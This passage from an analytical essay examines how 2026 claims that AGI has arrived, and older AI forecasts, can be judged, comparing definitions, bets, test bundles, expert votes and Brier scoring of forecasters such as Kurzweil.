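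Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips AI companies use to train and run their models. In March he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to an NDTV opinion column, the question was whether an AI that could launch, scale and run a billion-dollar company on its own would count as AGI. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we have achieved AGI."

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) treats the billion-dollar company as Huang's own definition, while in NDTV's account it came from the question. Huang accepted the definition by answering, so a judge can hold him to it either way. It is easier to check than most definitions of AGI because people can look for such a company. But according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang's evidence was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw,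 and an agent can be popular without running a company. In September, after a stronger model had come out, the technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that an AI-built business of that size was still "a hypothetical".

On an earnings call before his next declaration, Huang said that "for many tasks" AGI was already here, and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point" (quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*). This criterion is much weaker, since a pocket calculator also beats people at many tasks. In Hernández-Orallo's notation, Huang had reduced the set of tasks M to those that machines already did well.

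OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and three days later Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Roytburg found no mention of the billion-dollar company in the post. Huang had offered a definition in March, though no evidence that met it. Astra's test scores were impressive, but his September claim can't be judged at all because it came without a definition.

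Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester, a research consultancy, quotes both remarks in its post *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, since Nvidia sells the chips, but the missing definition is the better objection because it would apply even to a speaker with nothing to sell.

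Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also told Roytburg that nobody had achieved AGI, "even though the models are astounding". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only with him supervising it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an earlier model than Astra, so his test doesn't show what Astra can do.

Halperin's other test was the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. His rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra economic growth should raise the real rate by about a point, so investors who expected growth of 10% would push it to near 10%. Real rates are far below that, and Astra's release barely moved them. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so real rates are a useful check on executives' claims. But they reflect expected growth, and a machine could match a well-educated adult and still add little to growth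 if companies were slow to use it.

### Greg Brockman's "AGI era"

Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful than Huang. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at Astra's launch he told reporters "it might be about this model" when they asked whether it marked the arrival of AGI, left users to decide, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes a firmer remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there." When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

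Brockman therefore gave his own opinion, not a company declaration. Some coverage dropped that distinction. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), leaves out "personally", much as people dropped the "may" from Amodei's twelve-month statement about code.

Before the launch, Brockman had been vaguer still. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. That is hard to refute because he named no threshold and allowed for three models, but a poll could test it, since the claim is about what most people think.

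He had given a clearer standard that spring. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a machine-made podcast summary, quotes him as expecting AGI "within the next couple years". He said its abilities would still be uneven, but AI would at least be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra falls short of that standard. OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of practical tasks. Brockman did not claim in September that Astra met the standard, and his forecast still has time to come true.

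He also told reporters that AGI had arrived piece by piece, not in the single moment he had originally predicted (Fortune, 2026). This is an honest correction if he means that his old picture of AGI was wrong. But it also makes the claim easier to defend, because a gradual arrival has no specific date that anyone can check.

### What OpenAI has meant by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to an article on the launch in the newsletter Tech Trenches. Fortune reported OpenAI's definition as systems that do all such work as well as people or better, while The Next Web reported it as systems that are generally smarter than humans. These are three different standards. A system that outperformed people at 60% of the work, measured by its value, would meet the charter's definition but not Fortune's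 version.

The charter doesn't say whether physical work counts, which matters a great deal for a model that runs on a computer, or whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most of the money people earn. Still, its criterion is about work, and OpenAI has a test of that. GDPval, which the company published in 2025, measures performance on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found no GDPval score for Astra in either the launch announcement or the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The newsletter accepts that a missing score doesn't disprove AGI and that a high one wouldn't prove it, because GDPval's tasks are much shorter than a job.

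A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, The Information reported. Profit is easy to audit but is a poor proxy for general ability. A company could earn that much from a narrow product that everyone needs, or build a very capable system and earn little because competitors sell similar ones cheaply.

OpenAI and Microsoft added the expert panel to their deal in October 2025, then changed the deal again on 27 April 2026. Before the second change, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have stopped once AGI was reached. They now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Brockman told reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

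Tech Trenches emphasizes the 129 days between the change and Brockman's "AGI era", but concedes that the dates don't prove a motive. The change removed a commercial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI and one for Microsoft to dispute the claim. If Brockman is right that no trigger remains, he could make any claim about AGI without an expert panel checking it.

Sam Altman has become less keen on the term "AGI" while suggesting that AGI is here. In the summer of 2025 he called it "not a super-useful term", Fortune (2025) reported. Late that year, according to NDTV, he said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and added, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs". More recently he called it an "irrelevant marketing term" but thought AGI was "sort of" here, or close, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. Dropping a vague term is fine, but someone who forecast AGI can't drop the term when a judge asks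 for a definition and then take credit for its arrival.

### Two accounts of who moved the standard

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It argues that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

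Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that four academics used to judge whether AI is generally intelligent. At the level of the Turing test, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries. The academics concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels. They thought it unreasonable to require the third before calling a machine generally intelligent, because few people ever reach it.

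They see the objections as examples of the AI effect. A set of reading notes, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence* (2026), quotes their complaint about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success, always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but "barely articulate", in Musser's phrase. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had declared in 2023 that AGI had been achieved.

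Philosophers raised several objections to the *Nature* article in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here*. Daniel Story accused its writers of shifting their own definition. They define AGI by what humans can do, but call it biased towards humans to require abilities that need a body. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that people do, their definition includes it, and they have narrowed the definition after choosing it. They could fix this by defining AGI as competence at tasks that someone can do through a keyboard and screen, which would be clearer but less general.

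Tim Maudlin objected to judging by behaviour alone. A large enough table of stored answers could reply sensibly to any typed question without being intelligent, so it matters how a machine produces its answers. The objection is much older than language models, so Maudlin isn't tightening the criteria by raising it. But it shows only that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, and gives no way to tell when a machine is intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that the four academics slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing. The difference matters when a forecast names AGI, because the forecaster may have meant a much more demanding standard than general intelligence.

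Others think AI companies relaxed the standard. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance to keep them apart, but leading companies now try to erase it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to NDTV, he has agreed that companies are watering down the term and has blamed hype, some of it meant to raise money. His company competes with OpenAI, so he too has an interest in what counts as AGI. NDTV also reports Chollet's complaint that defining AGI as the automation of routine tasks describes an assembly line, not intelligence.

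Both accounts can be right, because they are about different people. A judge can check each person against what they published earlier.

| Who | What counts as AGI | When they said so | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | 2018 | OpenAI has not shown it |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | General ability, including tasks nobody trained the model to do | 2023 | Yes, in their view, by 2023 |
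| Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage | Eight of ten listed tasks, as strong evidence of generality | December 2024 | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
| Forrester | Pursuing goals across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools | August 2025 | Yes, in its view, but "barely" |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | February 2026 | Yes, in their view, already |
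| Huang | Running a billion-dollar company | March 2026 | No example |
| Huang | No definition | September 2026 | Nobody can say |

Forrester deserves credit for setting its criteria a year before Astra, and it used them to accuse Marcus of pushing AGI towards superintelligence. But a system can pass Forrester's first stage, "competent AGI", without meeting its general definition, because the stage requires effective work within one specific domain under close supervision, while the definition requires autonomous action across domains. The post also says the result came a year earlier than anybody thought possible, even though Forrester had forecast the first stage for 2026 to 2030.

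The charge against Marcus is partly fair. He helped write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, then answered Huang with a list that includes Nobel-calibre discoveries. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the definition concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Still, Marcus published the list 20 months before Astra, so he didn't invent it to deny that Astra had succeeded. Both standards are public, but one is harder to meet than the other, so he should say which one he is using.

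### Astra against older tests

Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society, which has a journal and a conference on the subject, published an assessment. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

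Many of the older proposals don't suit a language model. The coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The robot student test requires one to earn a university degree. AI researcher Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid for. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

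Astra did best on closed problems with definite answers. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores depended on the harness. It did worse on longer practical work, scoring 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. These percentages don't measure how close Astra is to general intelligence, and the society did not add them up. They suggest that Astra's ability is uneven, which matters if AGI requires competence at almost everything.

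The society also distinguished Astra from a more capable internal model at OpenAI. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form that a computer can check. The proof still needed independent scrutiny. Even if the proof is right, the internal model found it, and a judge of Huang's claim should count only what Astra did.

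TechRepublic and Tech Trenches both report that Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there" at the launch. The society credits the quote to the Stratechery interview, which doesn't contain it. The mistake is small, but it would matter to anyone trying to work out whether he held that view before the launch.

### Why the wording matters more now

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that vagueness about AGI matters more as it gets closer. Suppose that a machine meets a lenient definition in 2026 and a strict one in 2036. A 1990 forecast of AGI before 2100 is right under both definitions, and a 1990 forecast of AGI by 2010 is wrong under both. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is right only under the lenient one. Few forecasts made in 1990 fell inside that ten-year gap, but many made by 2026 do, so whether a forecast is right often depends on the definition.

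Huang's billion-dollar company criterion is too vague to judge without more detail. An NDTV column jokes that the question never required the company to survive. The question also leaves open whether a billion dollars means annual sales or what investors would pay for the company, and how much people may help. A usable version might require a company, founded after 1 January 2027, to have audited sales of $1 billion in one year while people spend no more than 100 hours running it. Anyone could still object that this is a poor definition of AGI, but they would have to do so before the company existed.

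Forecasters have tried several ways to fix a criterion in advance. The most instructive are a list of tasks judged by a panel, a set of existing tests, and a vote by experts.

### A list of tasks and a panel

Marcus and Brundage agreed on a bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, set out the terms, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

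1. watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
2. read new novels and answer questions about them that go beyond the literal text
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
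6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
10. turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify

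The list has much in its favour. It covers very different abilities, it sets a deadline, and Marcus and Brundage both accepted it before the outcome. They agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of the "general" in AGI. The bet allows some tailoring, but not a separate system built for each task. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

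By their own account, four of the tasks are ones that ordinary adults might do, two need expert ability and four push at the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that did all of the first six would therefore still need at least two of the four hardest. Turning proofs into checkable form looks the most achievable of these. The second would then have to be a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. A reader commenting on the bet said that these went beyond AGI and that Marcus had "probably got a good deal".

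Brundage accepted this at long odds. He gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, while Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. If Brundage values each dollar equally, he should take the bet only if his probability p of winning satisfies

$$2{,}000p > 20{,}000(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

Both men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. If Marcus won, it would show that Brundage had been overconfident, but not that Marcus had thought Brundage was unlikely to win.

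The bet could fail at the judging stage, where the judges have "broad discretion" and may take months. They must decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost (the suggested figure is $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work), even if no system has done it. This stops Marcus from winning merely because nobody expected a task to be profitable, but the judges may have to decide what a system could have done if somebody had tried.

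Words such as "engaging" and "Pulitzer-calibre" leave room for the AI effect too. Judges who know which books come from AI may mark them down, as the participants in the study by Millet and colleagues did with AI-made art. Marcus and Brundage tightened some of the wording early. They clarified that the obituaries should match those of the New York Times, and that 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics would do for the last task if the system got all 20 right. A system with a 95% chance on each proof would pass with a probability of only

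$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

so the pass mark is far stricter than it may look. It is fair, because they published it well before the deadline.

A good task list should name the judges and their replacements, and state the number of attempts, the pass rate that words such as "reliably" stand for, and how much human help is allowed. For books and screenplays, judges should read the machine's work mixed with comparable human work, without knowing which is which.

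### A fixed bundle of tests

Metaculus asks when a "weakly general AI" will be publicly known. To count, a single unified system must meet four conditions:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
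- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

Forecasters know exactly what they are predicting, and no judge has to define intelligence. The system must also be able, for example, to explain its answers or describe its progress in the game, so that nobody can join four specialised programs and call the result general.

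The conditions are now dated, though. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so someone has to decide which Turing test would have won its medal. Winograd schemas turned out not to require the common sense that their designers expected. Read strictly, the SAT condition is nearly impossible for a modern language model to meet, because companies train models on web text that almost certainly contains more than ten SAT exams. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition, much as language models fail Turing's forecast if his storage figure counts.

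Bundles also multiply small doubts. If a system has a 90% chance of meeting each of the four conditions, and the chances are independent, it meets all four only

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of the time. One awkward condition can hold up the whole question for years, even if nobody thinks it is the important one.

In 2023 the median forecast was around 2026. By late July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, although models had improved enormously. The most likely reason is that companies gain little from meeting some of the conditions, such as having their best model explore an old Atari game within 100 hours or keeping SAT exams out of its training data. The median therefore partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to bother running the tests, so quoting it as a forecast of AGI is too loose.

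The question can also resolve on a confident and credible statement by the system's developers. That avoids a long wait for a demonstration, but lets the people with the most to gain influence the decision. A good bundle of tests should name the exact version of each test and a substitute in case one becomes unavailable. It should require an independent run on new questions and state what happens if nobody runs a test by the deadline. Its authors should also say in advance whether the bundle defines AGI or is only a proxy for it.

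### A majority of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, lets its panel decide whether AGI exists. In a survey from April and May 2026, it asked panel members how likely it was that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, expected it in 2047.

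Quoting "2050" alone would exaggerate the experts' confidence. Someone who gives both median answers thinks the chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

so they think it more likely than not that AGI will arrive after 2050 or not before 2100.

The definition behind the forecast requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. Suppose there are 500 such occupations of equal economic value. A system that meets that standard in 499 of them fails. Under OpenAI's charter, AI need only outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so, if physical work is left aside, a system that outperforms people in 251 of these occupations would pass. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI could give dates decades apart only because one uses the charter and the other uses the forecast's definition.

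A vote avoids relying on a test that might turn out to be a poor proxy. Experts can consider new evidence, including failures that nobody thought of in 2026. A vote also settles who decides, which the charter left open.

But the AI effect can act on the voters themselves. An expert who responds to each advance by giving more weight to whatever machines still lack, like Santoro and Monin's participants, may never vote yes. Employees of AI companies might lean the other way. The result can also change when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a panel has 100 computer scientists, 60% of whom say that AGI exists, and 100 economists, 35% of whom do. The yes vote is

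$$\frac{60 + 35}{200} = 47.5\%$$

so AGI hasn't arrived. If the organisers later replace 40 of the economists with computer scientists who vote like the others, the yes vote becomes

$$\frac{84 + 21}{200} = 52.5\%$$

and it has.

The organisers can reduce these problems by fixing the mix of fields in advance and asking the same question each time, with the definition printed above it. They should decide what share of members must reply, whether a single vote is enough or the majority must hold for a year, and who takes over if the institute closes before 2100. It would also help to ask each new member what evidence would make them vote yes, and to show them their answer before they vote.

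## Scoring a forecaster under strict and lenient readings

Careful criteria help only with future forecasts, and most existing ones are worded more loosely. A judge can find the original text, compare the tests, check the forecaster's own claims and still have two defensible verdicts on some forecasts. One doubtful forecast seldom matters, but several that favor the same forecaster can decide which of two forecasters has the better record.

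### The Brier score

When forecasts come with probabilities, judges often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome o counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For N forecasts with probabilities p,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

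Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so the penalty is sixteen times as large when the event doesn't happen. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

### Ten milestones and two readings

Suppose that in 2026 an optimist gives each of ten AI milestones an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2030, and a pessimist gives each of them a 20% chance.

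At the deadline, AI has clearly reached three milestones and clearly missed four. The other three forecasts said that AI would book family holidays, write a hit song and draw up school timetables. AI does all three, but a parent approves the payments, a singer rewrites a verse and a teacher fixes a few clashes. AI has therefore met three milestones on a strict reading, which requires it to do the whole job alone, and six on a lenient reading, which allows some human help.

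On the strict reading, the optimist scores

$$\frac{3 \times 0.04 + 7 \times 0.64}{10} = 0.46$$

and the pessimist scores

$$\frac{3 \times 0.64 + 7 \times 0.04}{10} = 0.22$$

The table gives the scores for each number of milestones that a judge might accept.

| Milestones met | Optimist | Pessimist | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strict) | 0.46 | 0.22 | Pessimist |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Pessimist |
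| 5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | Tie |
| 6 (lenient) | 0.28 | 0.40 | Optimist |

The ranking reverses even though the forecasts and the machines' performance are the same under both readings. All three disputes depend on whether a person may help, so the judge's decision on that one question determines which forecaster ranks higher.

Under the lenient reading, the optimist's score of 0.28 beats the pessimist's, but it is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. He would need AI to meet seven milestones to beat 0.25, and the pessimist would need it to meet three or fewer.

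The choice of reading affects confident forecasters' scores the most. When a judge changes one verdict from missed to met, a forecaster's score changes by (1 − 2p)/N. With ten milestones, the score moves by 0.06 for a forecast of 80% or 20%, by 0.02 for 60% or 40%, and not at all for 50%. If our two forecasters had said 60% and 40%, their strict scores would be 0.30 and 0.22, and their lenient scores 0.24 and 0.28. The ranking would still reverse, but the gaps between their scores would be much smaller.

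### Ten real forecasts for 2026

Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, has a similar list. In January the blogger made ten forecasts for the year, five at about 80% probability and five at about 20%, and on 13 August reviewed them with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Task for AI by the end of 2026 | Probability | The blogger's verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
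| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a fairly coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Close, and on track |
| Make a passable two-hour story game from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Probably met |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
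| Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at the game *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not met |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not met |
| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not met |
| Make an excellent text adventure lasting ten hours | 20% | Not met |
| Write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science outlet | 20% | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

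The deadline is the end of December, so no score is final. If the year had ended in August, a strict judge might have accepted only the Pokémon and Olympiad forecasts, for a Brier score of 0.22. A lenient judge might have also accepted the party, the story game and the paper, for a score of 0.16.

The gap is small because a lenient reading improves the blogger's score in some cases and worsens it in others. Accepting the party and the story game improves the score, since the blogger thought both likely, but accepting the paper worsens it, since the blogger thought it unlikely. A judge who wants to know whether a forecaster is picking convenient readings can check for verdicts like this last one, which worsen the forecaster's score.

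Even so, the blogger's critics had the stronger argument about the paper. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that software could check, but several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write it up. The forecast's wording was "write a paper", and the blogger admitted having thought mostly about the mathematics.

The blogger also pointed out that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work. So a list with clear criteria can still favour optimists. The score measures how well someone forecast those tasks, and a judge needs a separate argument to extend the result to AI in general.

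### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009

Ray Kurzweil gave dates for his forecasts but usually no probabilities, so a judge can only count hits and misses. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009 and 2019. He later assessed 147 of his forecasts and counted 127 as correct, or 86%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, described 12 of the 127 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Holding Kurzweil to his dates would leave 115 correct, or 78%.

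Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the analysis of Dreyfus's predictions, asked volunteers to check the book's description of 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided it into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, working through a website that gave volunteers points, judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

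The two groups judged the same statements under slightly different conditions. Armstrong gave the first group the statements in random order and told them to judge each one separately from its neighbours. The second group chose which statements to rate and didn't receive that instruction, so some of its members may have marked a statement as false because the one beside it was false. Members of the second group could also see a previous volunteer's verdict before adding their own.

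Armstrong's rules were partly lenient and partly strict. He gave Kurzweil two extra years, so a forecast for 2009 counted as correct if it came true by 2011. But he told volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and to decide what words such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999. With hindsight, a vague phrase can seem to describe exactly what happened.

One commenter noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call something "common" if people could buy it, whatever its price, and "typical" if nobody would be surprised to see it. Other people reserve "typical" for things whose absence would surprise them. A forecaster who reads his own predictions this loosely can honestly report far more hits than other people would find.

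### How the list changes the total

A forecaster's score can depend on how a book is divided into statements, and two fair-minded people may divide it differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first part false and the second true, so if the parts count as two statements, Kurzweil gets half marks even though his forecast of intelligent roads failed.

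A forecaster's score also depends on how linked statements are counted. Suppose a forecaster makes four linked statements about robots, which all come true, and four about virtual reality, which all fail because the headsets never sold. If each statement counts separately, the score is four out of eight, or 50%. If the forecaster counts the four robot successes separately but the virtual reality failures as one mistake, the score is four out of five, or 80%. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested, without evidence, that Kurzweil might have counted this way.

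Trivial forecasts raise a forecaster's score too. Armstrong told his volunteers to give full credit for them, because things can look obvious in hindsight when they weren't at the time. His example of a true prediction was "Computers will get faster." But suppose someone makes ten bold forecasts, gets one right, and adds thirty safe ones that all come true. Their success rate rises from 10% to 78%, although their bold forecasts are no better.

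The Brier score has the same weakness. If the optimist who scored 0.46 on ten milestones also gives a 99% chance to each of ten near-certainties, and all of them happen, his average falls to about 0.23. Two people's scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions or questions of similar difficulty.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 assessors gave 3,078 verdicts.

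| Verdict | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 50% |

The assessors often disagreed. On a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, the standard deviation of the verdicts on a statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half said "true" and half "false". They all agreed on only five statements, all of which they judged false, including ones about phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing simulation of touch. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, over the statement that computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". The answer depends on which students an assessor has in mind.

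Dan Luu, who writes about computing, objected in 2022 that readers had taken the table to mean that 12% of Kurzweil's forecasts were true, when 12% is the share of verdicts that were "true". If one assessor in eight calls every statement true and the other seven call every statement false, 12.5% of verdicts are "true" although no statement has much support. Luu averaged the verdicts on each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true".

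The objection to the 12% is right, but averaging makes "true" hard to reach. If seven assessors say "true" and one says "false", the average is 1.5, halfway between "true" and "weakly true". Luu admits that other ways of combining the verdicts, such as taking the median, are defensible. He also complained that assessors could skip statements, but this matters less for 2019, since 24 of the 34 assessors rated every statement.

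The choice of date matters as well. A commenter writing in 2020 observed that several of Kurzweil's software forecasts, including speech transcription and machine translation in conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. Many of his forecasts stay true once they become true, so anyone who ignores the dates will see his record improve every decade.

### Luu's stricter marking

Luu also scored forecasts himself, mostly those of futurists from a Wikipedia list. He judged the statements as written and left out those too vague to judge, such as claims that something "may" happen. For three people he gave both a strict figure and a more generous one.

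| Forecaster | Strict score | More generous score | What the generous score allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 4 of 59 (7%) | 7 of 62 (11%) | Borderline items that Luu had left out |
| Michio Kaku, a physicist | 3% | 6% | Full credit for a forecast that was half right |
| Steve Yegge, a software engineer | 4.5 of 9 (50%) | 7 to 8 of 9 (78–89%) | Getting the direction right |

Lenient scoring barely helps Kurzweil and Kaku, but it raises Yegge's record from mediocre to very good. This is because Yegge was usually right about where software was heading and a little wrong about the details or the speed, whereas much of what Kurzweil described for 2009 and 2019 had not happened at all.

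A strict reading can still count a good forecast as wrong. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating natural selection, remained a minor technique. Luu marked the statement wrong because the "and" requires both halves to be true. A commenter on Armstrong's results praised it because few people in 1999 would have believed the half about neural networks, which became the basis of modern AI.

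Luu also wasn't consistent about whether to judge forecasts by their wording or their spirit. He accepted the forecast that people could give spoken commands to their computers in 2009 because it was technically possible, though he thought it failed in spirit. But he rejected Kurzweil's forecast of computers that make art and music by 2019, saying it might be technically true but was not close in spirit. Applying the same rule to both would have changed one verdict. Even if Luu had wrongly rejected ten forecasts, though, Kurzweil's score would be only 14 of 59, or 24%, far below 86%.

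Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet on his own exams, takes the opposite approach. He waits for someone to say something unlikely and then bets against it, and Luu reports that he had won all 23 of his bets by that time. Statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Luu quotes, pointed out that Caplan had been lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. A judge who gives optimists credit when their forecasts are off by a year should also consider that Caplan won this bet by only a month.

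Luu thinks Caplan's record shows good judgement about which bets to take but gives little idea of what the future will look like. A forecaster can avoid being wrong by predicting big changes only when they are almost certain. This is a reason to compare Caplan with the people he bet against, who answered the same questions, rather than with Kurzweil.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply over the following three years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they faced a trade-off, since vague statements are more likely to come true but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely.

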